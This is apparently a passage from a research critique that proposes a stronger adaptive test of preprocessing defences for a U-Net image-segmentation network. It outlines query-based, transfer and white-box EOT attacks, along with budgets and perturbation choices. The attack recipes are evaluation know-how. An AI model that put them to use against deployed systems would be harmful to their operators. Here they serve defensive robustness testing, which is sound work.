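An adaptive test would first repeat both attacks, sending every query through the defended system. For the random defences, the attacker should be able to average the outputs of repeated queries, and the test should report the damage at several query totals, for example 500, 5,000 and 50,000. It should score each finished image several times on fresh random draws, because an image may have succeeded during the search only through a lucky draw. The attacker also needs a wider choice of perturbations, including coarser noise and lower frequencies that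 a 3 × 3 filter barely changes. Running the search once with the true mask and once with the network's first prediction would show how much the attack depends on the true mask.

The test should also include a transfer attack. Dietrich and McShannon trained their U-Net in 26 minutes on one graphics card, using public data. Anyone could train a similar network, put a copy of the defence in front of it and compute gradients through both. Qin and colleagues set transfer attacks aside because attackers rarely have the target's training data, but here attackers could download it.

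A white-box attack on the defended U-Net would show how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights secret. Blur, rescaling, shifts and the median filter all have usable gradients, and EOT would handle the random draws. With 256 × 256 pixel images and a small network, even 300 steps with 20 draws each would take little compute.
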